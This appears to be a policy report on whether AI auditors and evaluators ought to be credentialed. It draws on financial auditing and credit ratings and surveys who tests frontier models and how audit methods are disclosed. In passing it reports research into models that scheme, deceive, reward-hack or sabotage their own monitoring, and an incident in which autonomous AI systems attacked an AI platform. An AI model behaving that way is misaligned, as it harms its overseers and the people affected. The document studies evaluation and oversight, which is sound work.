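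The official announcement from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), leaves contractors with self-assessments and some government-led assessments for now. The review received more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The 2,000 contractors that paid early have gained little so far, which may make companies less willing to hurry when they are told to meet the next deadline.

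### Credit-rating agencies

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings to decide how much capital brokers must hold, and it counted only those from "nationally recognized" agencies. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch qualified at once. Other regulators adopted the same list, which meant that many investors needed a rating from a firm on it.

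To win recognition from the SEC, a new rating agency had to show that the market widely used its ratings, but investors had little reason to use ratings that regulators ignored. The SEC recognised four more agencies by the early 1990s, but mergers brought the total back to three by 2000.

Congress replaced this process in 2006 with published criteria and deadlines for the SEC's decisions. About ten agencies are now on the list, but the original three still account for well over 90 per cent of outstanding ratings. They also dominated the business before 1975, so the approval rule can't fully explain their dominance. Borrowers want ratings from agencies that investors already know, and thirty years of protection helped make these three very well known.

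Official recognition did not stop credit rating agencies from giving inflated ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the 2008 crash, found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that grade. The bank selling a security chose and paid the rating agency, and could go to another if it expected a low rating.

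The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch gained market share in corporate ratings, the two larger agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. More competition gave borrowers more chances to find a generous agency. This suggests that approving more AI auditors may not by itself raise quality while developers still choose and pay them.

In 2010 Congress told federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. This reduced the demand those rules had created, without closing any rating agency. The approach deserves more attention in AI, because once a law requires an approved auditor's report, companies will buy the report even if nobody trusts it.

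### Financial audit and the Big Four

In the United States, any accounting firm may audit public companies if it meets the registration rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the audit regulator. Well over a thousand firms have registered, but Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC audit nearly all of the largest companies. A bank with offices in sixty countries wants an auditor with staff in all of them, and its investors want a name they recognise.

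Approval rules only partly explain the limited choice of auditors. Ownership rules that keep accountants in control of audit firms make it harder for challengers to raise outside money, and independence rules reduce the choice further. Suppose Deloitte audits a bank, PwC designed the bank's financial systems and KPMG audits its closest rival. If the bank wants to change auditors and keep its secrets from its rival's auditor, EY is its only option.

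Mergers in 1989 and 1998 reduced the eight large audit firms to five. In March 2002, prosecutors charged one of them, Enron's auditor Arthur Andersen, with obstruction of justice. Clients left within weeks, a jury convicted the firm in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. Nearly all its large clients moved to one of the remaining four firms. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm had already collapsed.

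The authorities have been more careful since. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters, and American prosecutors accepted $456 million and outside monitoring instead of seeking a conviction, which could have left only three big audit firms. In 2023 the German audit regulator punished EY for its work on Wirecard, a payments company that had reported €1.9 billion it didn't have. It barred EY from taking new audit clients of public importance for two years but let it keep existing ones. Even a short ban can put a firm out of business. In 2006 Japan suspended PwC's affiliate ChuoAoyama from most of its audit work for two months, and the firm lost many clients and closed the following year.

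This caution weakens the argument that fear of losing accreditation will keep auditors strict. In the earlier example, a 15 per cent chance of detection made the expected loss $150,000, more than the $100,000 of work that leniency protected. If the regulator would remove a large firm in only one in five cases of detected leniency, the expected loss falls to $30,000 and leniency becomes profitable again. A small firm, which the regulator can easily do without, still faces the full threat.

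### When do public bodies do the work themselves?

A government can also employ its own auditors instead of approving private ones. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine high-risk auditing regimes, mainly in the United States. For each regime, they asked who developed the audit method, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

Public bodies did more of the auditing where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the evidence was sensitive. They also did more where a few companies dominated the industry. In aviation, they were heavily involved in all three parts of auditing. In nuclear cybersecurity, public inspectors and the plants' own staff collect the evidence, and public bodies judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks only the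 auditors. Private firms also do most of the auditing of companies' annual reports.

This pattern depends a good deal on the number of audits. A regulator can visit every nuclear plant, but there are too many new wireless devices for it to test them all. The Cyber AB likewise considers it infeasible for the government to assess the whole defence industry under CMMC.

Frontier AI looks more like nuclear power in this respect, since only a few companies build the most capable models. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in tests that need access to a model's internals or could reveal how to cause great harm. They would have private firms, under public oversight, handle most audits of governance and security and most tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs. The Illinois audits fit this second group fairly well, because they mostly check whether a developer followed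 its own safety framework.

The comparison shows who audits, but not whether the audits work. A public body may also be responsible for an audit while private employees do much of the work. The Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes later killed 346 people. Staffing is also difficult. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI, and a government would have to compete for them with the companies they would be auditing.

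### Stringency, concentration or haste?

These causes overlap, but we can still judge which single change would have helped most in each case. The judgements below can't be tested, since we can't replay events with that change made.

| Harm | Main cause | Change that would have helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Queue for device certificates | Demand imposed too fast | Designating bodies first, then renewing certificates in stages |
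| Device makers dropping products | Strict rules for products | Lighter evidence requirements where risk is low |
| Expected queue for CMMC | Demand imposed too fast, then stringency | A slower start, smaller teams and quicker background checks |
| Few recognised rating agencies before 2006 | Concentrated power to approve | Published criteria and deadlines |
| Inflated ratings | Sellers choosing and paying the agency | A different way of choosing and paying |
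| Reluctance to remove a large audit firm | Concentration among firms | More firms able to audit large companies |

Strict approval requirements did less damage alone than when combined with a deadline. The Cyber AB has asked the Pentagon to allow teams of two, which would turn 370 CMMC teams into 550 without training anyone. That would help, but 550 teams would still be far too few for 80,000 contractors. In medical devices, the EU removed the immediate danger by moving the deadline, without changing the designation requirements.

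However, a delay only fixes a temporary shortage. If 600 companies need an audit this year and auditors can do only 200, spreading the first audits over three years solves the problem if each certificate lasts three years. If certificates last only one year, the auditors will be 400 audits short every year, whatever the starting date. Regulators therefore need to compare yearly capacity with yearly renewals, and CMMC would have failed that test by a wide margin.

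For the largest AI developers, the more likely danger is that a few auditors will dominate the market. Illinois will require only a few audits a year from 2028, so two or three capable auditors could probably do them all. If one of them signed off on a developer's false claims, the state would have to either keep a bad auditor or leave that auditor's clients with almost nobody else to hire.

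## Who evaluates AI now, and whom would a strict credential shut out?

Hundreds of firms sell AI assurance, but probably only a few dozen organisations can test a frontier model in depth, and AI developers choose which of them get access. A strict credential wouldn't change that choice much at first. It would do more harm to people who examine AI without selling audits, such as students, reporters and gig workers, who have found some of the best-known faults in AI systems.

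### Many assurance firms, few frontier testers

An estimated 524 firms were selling AI assurance in the UK in 2024 and employed about 12,600 people, according to *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Of these firms, 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms, 84 specialised in AI assurance, and 33 were in-house adopters. Developers and adopters made up almost half the total, and neither is an obvious source of independent audits. The count excludes universities and charities because they don't sell assurance.

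DSIT also includes advice, training and help with procedures, as well as technical tools for assessing systems, so a consultant who writes a bank's AI policy counts as much as a laboratory that tests models.

The supply is much smaller for frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, acknowledges that few outside organisations can assess these models rigorously and securely. Developers set the security requirements, so they partly decide how many organisations qualify. The available lists of evaluators are also short. Bak-Coleman counts twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). Governments have a separate network of ten institutes, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

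Those 22 organizations include some that don't run tests, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, and leave out contractors such as Booz Allen, which evaluates AI for its clients. A full worldwide list would probably still have closer to 50 organizations than 500.

The gap exists mostly because the work is different. An auditor can check a hiring tool's pass rates from a spreadsheet of its decisions. Testing whether a frontier model would sabotage its own monitoring takes specialists, a lot of computing power, a secure place to work and the developer's permission.

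### Who tests frontier models?

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four outside groups that will work with the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own over long tasks. According to its website, it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and advises the European AI Office. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating developers provided their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it.

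Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months inside OpenAI to investigate whether training encourages scheming and whether anyone could detect it.

Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for analysing what AI agents do. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing whether OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

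The main government testers are Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to let both test its frontier models, according to the *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). CAISI also tested a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It didn't need the company's permission because DeepSeek had published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. The model was competitive on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported but did worse on tests CAISI had kept private.

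Some groups mostly review evidence that others produce. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which has reviewed OpenAI's work on training models' written reasoning, argues that producing facts and analysing evidence may need very different skills. An exam on running model tests could therefore fail a very good reviewer.

### What limits the supply?

The first constraint is a shortage of skilled people. The Frontier Model Forum finds that few people can both draw out a model's full capabilities and understand a field such as biosecurity in depth. Developers want to hire the same people. Some people do leave developers for evaluators, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee recently left for METR. But a rich developer can usually pay more, and may try to buy the evaluator. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire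 for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Access limits what even a skilled team can find. Outside testers have often seen only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development, such as the 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked an AI platform. Apollo itself wants the deeper access it argues for, but the argument is sound, because a test of the finished model can't show what an earlier version did inside the company.

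Ordinary assurance firms have a milder version of this problem. DSIT warns that outside firms can't develop suitable tools without access to models, and suggests that developers' better access may explain why they are the largest group of suppliers.

Evaluations vary a lot in how much computing power they need. Asking a chatbot a few hundred questions costs little, but running an agent through long tasks many times can be expensive. Developers have given METR free access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they charge for use. This saves METR money but leaves it dependent on the companies it evaluates.

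Funding creates a similar difficulty. METR has said it doesn't take money from frontier developers, which protects its independence but means it needs other funders. Bak-Coleman objects that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's members grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with strong views about AI risk. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the field still needs a sustainable way to pay for assessments.

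Liability could discourage evaluators of any size. A developer might sue over a damaging report, or a customer might sue after being harmed by a system that the evaluator had judged favourably. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering finding. Insurers will struggle to price the risk while it remains unclear who pays when an approved system causes harm. A credential that required insurance could then exclude people who were willing to pay for it but couldn't find a policy.

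### Do developers already decide who may evaluate?

A credential may not limit the supply of evaluators if developers already control access. This objection is mostly right for closed frontier models. OpenAI's pilot had four assessors, and recognising another twenty qualified evaluators wouldn't have increased that number.

OpenAI also controls much of what the four can do. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes narrower access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive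 conversation.

The restrictions still allow criticism. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The company told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

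Developers influence the agenda too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is normal in security research and often sensible, but the company being assessed is still defining part of the assessor's job.

An evaluator that wants a developer to give it access again has a reason to be lenient, much like an auditor who wants next year's fee. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, cannot stop this leniency. Some groups can resist the incentive more easily than others. Shlegeris writes that losing official relationships with developers would be unfortunate for Redwood but wouldn't threaten its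 existence.

The objection is much weaker where outsiders don't need permission. Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model, and a customer can test a public chatbot or a hiring tool. If a licence covered this work, these evaluators would need permission for the first time. Credentials will also matter more for closed models if developers start to need more evaluators, as the White House accord and the Illinois audits may require.

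An official credential could weaken or strengthen developers' control over who evaluates AI, depending on whether it includes a right of access. Suppose forty teams could do the work and developers would accept eight of them. If half of the forty earned the credential, regardless of whom developers prefer, only about four of the eight would still qualify. Developers could fill the other places from further down their lists or leave them empty. If developers had to admit every credentialed team, twenty teams could work.

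Neutral assignment is another way to loosen developers' control over who evaluates them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, fund audits from industry fees and assign the auditors itself. A developer could no longer drop an auditor for being difficult. But the fees would be opt-in, so a developer that wanted to keep choosing its own auditors might stay out. California's IVO designation includes neither industry-fee funding nor neutral assignment, so a designated evaluator would still need an invitation from a developer.

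Today's evaluators might not meet official requirements. Some White House officials and AI executives consider them too close to the top AI companies, Curi reports. For example, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, though METR says he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former developers are well suited to the work. A strict rule on personal and professional ties could therefore cause the shortage that NTIA warned of.

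### Students, campaigners, workers, reporters and hackers

Many useful findings come from audits that the company neither commissioned nor agreed to. California's AB 1405 probably doesn't affect most of these audits, but a broader or stricter rule could shut out the people who do them.

Requiring a minimum number of years in auditing would exclude most academics and nearly all students. Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at MIT when she and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Their 2018 study found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Gebru was working at Microsoft, which made one of the three programs, so an independence rule could have excluded her too.

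Civil-society groups could struggle to meet a requirement that auditors carry insurance or be neutral about the technology. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which was campaigning against police use of facial recognition, used Amazon's software to compare photographs of members of Congress with a database of arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members. The test cost $12.33, and a $10,000 insurance premium would have made it about 800 times as expensive.

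People affected by a system often have a financial interest in an audit's result, which most independence rules forbid. In 2020 workers for the delivery company Shipt suspected that a new pay formula had cut their earnings. Willy Solis, one of the workers, and Dan Calacci, a researcher at MIT, organised an audit using pay records from about 200 workers. Roughly 40 per cent were earning less than before. The workers had a financial interest in the result, but nobody else outside the company had the data.

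A credential that required a contract with the audited company would shut out journalists. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated a higher risk. The vendor replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then showed that a tool generally can't meet both standards of fairness when the groups reoffend at different rates, so the investigation was valuable even to people who disagreed with its conclusion.

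A ban on auditing competitors might shut out security researchers employed by AI companies. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an account of a workshop, describes how Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, developed attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data. A strict independence rule could have barred him from testing any rival's model. The rule would have had a reasonable purpose, since a company might publicise a competitor's flaws and keep quiet about its own, but the model would still have been vulnerable.

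These people also face threats unrelated to credentials. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, saying that their data collection broke its rules. Many speakers at the workshop wanted a safe harbour for AI, which would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits or account bans if they followed stated conditions. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing protections cover security testing, but that the law should also explicitly cover testing for problems such as bias and harmful outputs. Someone who shows that a chatbot leaks passwords may therefore have better legal protection than someone who shows that it discriminates.

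If a safe harbour protects only credentialed testers, a voluntary certificate starts to work like a licence for uninvited audits. A student without the certificate could still test a model legally, but would risk a lawsuit that a certified auditor would not.

### African evaluators and the limits of participation

Evaluators in poorer countries are most likely to fail a requirement to have their own secure testing facilities. Including them in other people's projects may not help much, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined who designed the evaluations in twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025, and who controlled the computing, data, money and model access behind them.

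In four projects, outsiders controlled the resources and most or all of the design. For example, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a fetal ultrasound study led from Barcelona, but their staff got credit only for collecting images. In another five, African teams led the design but either relied on resources they didn't control or ran no models. The remaining three had more control over both design and resources, but only Sunbird AI's project in Uganda and the South African SAfriSenti had full control. Those two were also the only projects to reach what the study calls high independence.

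Adan and colleagues acknowledge that part of this result follows from their definitions. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so a team without resources could hardly score well. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical conclusion. The more informative finding is that leading the design never brought more than partial independence on its own.

More hardware wouldn't always have fixed the problem. The Barcelona study ran on a single consumer graphics card, and SAfriSenti had no outside funding and relied on university equipment, some cloud computing and volunteers. The African hospitals in the Barcelona study instead lacked expertise, institutional capacity and a say in the evaluation.

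The study also examined three joint testing exercises by the governments' network of institutes. In each one, the lead institutes also ran the models. Kenya, the network's only African member, started by annotating and analysing answers in Kiswahili. In the July 2025 exercise it wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but according to the records, a lead institute ran them. Canada also had no documented model runs in any exercise, so national income can't fully explain which countries ran the models. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

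Kenya's work in Kiswahili showed that models sometimes gave partial instructions for something harmful while adding a disclaimer. In the later exercise, the automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice scoring errors in Kiswahili, but they used scoring tools built by another institute.

A credential could easily make this division of labour permanent. Under AEF-1, evaluators should have enough access, computing, time and freedom to choose their methods to do a credible evaluation. None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documented all of AEF-1's conditions for the African participants, and Adan and colleagues think that few academic evaluations anywhere would. AEF-1 is a sensible description of good working conditions, but as an entry requirement it would exclude people because others had denied them those conditions.

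A certificate wouldn't solve Kenya's problem either. Its institute already has official status, a permanent team and a seat in the network, but the public record doesn't show that it has its own computing resources.

### Why five similar auditors can miss the same flaw

Excluding unusual evaluators matters because different people tend to miss different things. Suppose five auditors examine a model and each has a 50 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. If they all use the same method and therefore miss the same flaws, the chance is still 50 per cent.

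In the second case, a sixth auditor with the same training would not reduce the chance that everyone misses the flaw. A much weaker auditor with an unrelated method, who misses the flaw 70 per cent of the time, would cut that chance from 50 to 35 per cent. That auditor might well fail an exam, and the result would be correct as a measure of individual skill.

Real auditors fall somewhere between these extremes. The AI Evaluator Forum's members have overlapping staff. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, was a founding adviser to Transluce and co-founded the company behind the AIUC-1 standard. This doesn't prove that the groups miss the same flaws, and METR, Apollo and Transluce are asking different questions at OpenAI. The forum wants developers to use several evaluators with differing views and to let them publish their disagreements. A compulsory syllabus would tend to make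 evaluators' views more alike, especially if one body wrote it.

But many weak audits also create noise. The Frontier Model Forum says that inconsistent research designs already make results hard to compare. If each auditor has a 10 per cent chance of reporting a serious flaw in a sound model, five auditors can raise more false alarms than one. A developer that has to investigate them all may stop taking any of them seriously.

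| Five auditors | Chance of missing a real flaw | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, same mistakes | 50% | 10% |
| Independent, and one report is enough | 3% | 41% |
| Independent, and two must agree | 19% | 8% |

Independent auditors are much noisier than the uniform group if a regulator acts on every report, but they do better on both measures if it waits for two to agree. Their advantage shrinks as their mistakes become more alike, and it would disappear if most of them were careless. Some minimum standard may therefore be worth having even for someone who mainly wants variety.

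Waiting for auditors to agree can delay the response to a real problem, because sometimes only one of them has tested for it. Repeating that auditor's test would be quicker. Amazon said that the ACLU should have used a much stricter matching threshold than the software's default. It also complained that the ACLU had not published its data, which outsiders would have needed to rerun the test and see how much the threshold mattered.

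## Can publishing the audit method take the place of a credential?

A published method can replace a credential when outsiders can repeat the test and somebody acts on what they find. Many audits of public chatbots and hiring tools could meet both conditions. Most audits of frontier models can't, because readers have to take much of the auditor's work on trust. For those audits, a published method is more useful as a supplement to a credential than as a replacement.

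### The argument and its four premises

NTIA suggested that transparency about an audit's method and goals might be the most important check on quality. For that check to work without a credential, four things have to be true:

1. The auditor publishes the method.
2. Someone competent reads it.
3. That reader can recognise poor work from it.
4. The poor auditor then loses business or standing.

Suppose auditors do 100 poor audits in a year and publish a usable method for 60 of them. If competent people read half of those methods, spot the problem in half of what they read, and half of those discoveries lose the auditor business, then seven or eight of the 100 poor audits lead to lost business. A law that made every auditor publish a usable method would raise that only to twelve or thirteen.

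Even so, the law could change how auditors behave. In the earlier example, going easy on a client protected $100,000 of future work. If exposure costs an auditor $1 million in lost business, a 7.5 per cent chance of exposure means an expected loss of $75,000, so leniency is still profitable. At 12.5 per cent, the expected loss is $125,000, which is more than the work leniency protects.

### What a useful disclosure contains

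Three recent documents set out what evaluators should publish. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, lists minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, explains under five headings how it applies AEF-1.

The first is access and resources. According to Adan and colleagues' summary of the standard, an evaluator should at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally examine its internals. SecureBio asks for model versions without safety filters or safety training, discloses which versions it got, and tells readers if its access was too limited to assess something properly. Readers can then compare the access with the amount of work the evaluation required. For example, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, recorded that no outside evaluator had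 more than three weeks' continuous access to an OpenAI model before release.

SecureBio addresses conflicts of interest by disclosing whether it took money for the work and refusing any payment that depends on the result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) goes further by counting free use of a company's model as support and asking researchers to name whoever had the final say over design, analysis and publication.

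The third heading is analytic autonomy, meaning the evaluator chooses the methods and controls the interpretation. The fourth is transparent methods and results, under which SecureBio lists the tests it ran, the tools and settings, the scores and the dates of access.

The last heading covers sensitive information. Developers see SecureBio's report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio also states whether its redactions materially affect the conclusions.

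*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) draws on 25 earlier papers to propose a wider template, with three principles that apply to the whole audit and six features that cover particular facts about it. It then scores 20 published evaluation reports on frontier systems against the template. Each report gets 0 for an item it doesn't mention, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one.

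| Item on the card | What the auditor should report | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Justifications | Why these methods and measures suit the question | 1.10 |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the test to predict real behaviour | 0.56 |
| Limitations | What the evidence cannot support | 1.30 |
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | Scope, goal and when the findings go out of date | 1.25 |
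| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Model access, computing, time and funding | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose the auditors and who paid them | 0.15 |
| Review | Independent checks, contact details and corrections | 1.10 |

STREAM is narrower and more technical. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to write *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard has 28 questions in six groups, but some are alternatives, so about twenty apply to any one test.

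| Group | What the report should include | A fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat, the score that would raise or settle concern, a sample question and answer | A pass mark chosen after seeing the result |
| Construction and grading | Number and type of questions, how the authors wrote and checked the grading criteria, who or what graded | Graders who often disagree |
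| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, techniques for getting the model's best work | A low score caused by refusals |
| Model performance | Average and best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions | Reliance on one unlucky run |
| Baseline | Who the human comparison group were and how they did, or a reason for having none | "Experts" who were beginners |
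| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would disprove it, forecasts, time for review, disagreements | A rushed or one-sided reading |

Details of the audit method can matter a lot. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used a published biology benchmark but changed the multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but it also meant that o3's score couldn't be compared with scores on the original. Readers could know this only because OpenAI mentioned the change.

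STREAM and audit cards both grade the report rather than the work behind it, so the reader still has to decide whether the work was good enough. For example, an evaluator that had nobody review its findings would get full marks for the item on review in an audit card if it openly explained why.

### Reading an invented disclosure

The following disclosure is invented, but it is more informative than many real ones.

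> Northgate tested whether Orion 3 could break into a small company's network without human help. Orion's developer chose Northgate, paid it $80,000 regardless of the result, and gave it free access to the model. Northgate had five working days to test a pre-release version with the usual safety filters on. The model had one attempt at each of 40 tasks and could not install software. It completed six tasks. A computer science student completed ten. Northgate concludes that Orion 3 poses no serious risk of autonomous cyberattack. The developer read a draft and asked for two changes, which Northgate made.

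The safety filters are probably the most serious problem. Some of the 34 failures may have been refusals, and an attacker who bypassed the filters would have a more capable model than the one Northgate tested. Northgate doesn't report the number of refusals, so a careful reader would ask for it.

An attacker could also try more than once. If the model had an independent 15 per cent chance of completing any task at each attempt, it would complete about 80 per cent of tasks within ten attempts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the model might never manage some of them, so the true figure would be lower, but probably still well above 15 per cent.

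The ban on installing software also makes the test less realistic, because a real intruder would let the model use any tool. OpenAI has pointed out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, whereas current models can use tools and keep track of information over many steps.

The samples are too small to support the conclusion. Six successes in 40 tasks are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7 to 29 per cent, and one student is a weak baseline. Northgate also didn't say beforehand what score would count as a serious risk, so "no serious risk" is only its opinion of a 15 per cent success rate.

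The pre-release version may differ from the model that customers got, and Northgate's readers couldn't reconstruct exactly which configuration was tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, proposes a checklist that would let readers of those papers do so.

The fixed fee is reassuring, but the two changes might have removed anything from a password to the report's most damaging sentence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's access, notes or records can undermine an assessment's independence, or at least its credibility. Publishing the relevant contract terms would help readers judge how much control Orion's developer had.

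A reader can find all of these problems without knowing whether Northgate's staff have credentials. A certified auditor could have written the same report, and the certificate might have led people to read it less closely.

### How much do evaluators publish?

The 20 reports in the Audit Cards review scored an average of 0.86 out of 2. They covered scope and procedure fairly well but did much worse on the facts that would help a reader judge the auditor. Only seven specified the resources or access the evaluators had. Twelve gave some details of the evaluators' expertise, and three described their backgrounds. None gave criteria for deciding when its findings would be out of date.

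Only three reports contained any information about contracts, conflicts of interest, or how the developer selected or paid evaluators. These three mostly described arrangements for participants in human comparisons, not for the evaluation team.

Seven of the 20 reports came from METR, Apollo Research or government institutes, and the other 13 came from developers. The outside evaluators' reports averaged about 1.0 and the developers' about 0.8. But all seven outside reports scored zero on integrity, which is probably the most important item when a developer is paying the evaluator or granting it access. The scores are crude, and all the reports are older than AEF-1. SecureBio's current policy would score much higher.

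Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts and cite eight of them in their findings. Several said that people currently judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and by impressions of their work. One said that reports omit how evaluators were selected and trained because time is short, or because the writers think the technical details are enough to show quality. Those details may be enough for a reader who can follow them.

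Research papers have similar gaps. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits of how AI components, systems and their surroundings work together. More than half did not specify an auditor role, and fewer than 5 per cent cited an established standard or certification. The review is weak evidence about what commercial auditors do now, because nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one, and the search ended in late 2024.

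It is better evidence of how hard audits are to compare. The 58 documents contained more than 28 approaches and assessed 33 qualities, from technical performance to trust, so two such audits might share no measure.

### What auditors have good reason to withhold

Some of the information readers need is a trade secret, which may belong to the auditor. Suppose a firm spends $300,000 developing a test for hidden bias and has to publish it in full. A competitor can copy it for nothing and charge less, so the next firm may decide not to develop one. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, accepts that compulsory disclosure would turn auditors' methods into a commodity and might lock in standards too early. Langenbucher still thinks these drawbacks are worth accepting, because the alternative is certificates that outsiders cannot check.

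European law already tries to balance disclosure and secrecy when a computer makes a decision about someone. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that a company must explain such a decision well enough for the person to understand and contest it, but need not always disclose the algorithm. An auditor could similarly describe what a test measures without publishing its code, but outsiders couldn't then rerun the test.

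Openness can also make internal evaluations less honest. Companies often keep these evaluations private, and NTIA noted that pressure to open them to outsiders could discourage rigorous self-examination. An engineer who expects a journalist to read the report may write a blander one. This supports using outside auditors more than it supports letting them keep their methods secret.

Publishing everything about some tests would be dangerous, because a detailed account of how evaluators got a model to help with a weapon is also a set of instructions. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give such details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. This is sensible, but readers then have to trust the third party's competence and honesty about the hidden details, which is the same problem that credentials are meant to solve.

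Developers can also game a published test by training on its questions. SecureBio therefore keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on them. If a model scores 72 per cent on the shared tasks and 48 per cent on equally hard private ones, the developer has probably trained on the shared questions or very similar ones. The DeepSeek model did worse on CAISI's private tests, which shows why this precaution is useful.

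Outsiders can't judge questions that are kept private, though, so the better a test is protected against gaming, the more readers have to trust its author. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements for testing companies' models do particularly little to protect evaluators' privacy. Running an evaluator's questions on the developer's computers, for example, may reveal them to the developer.

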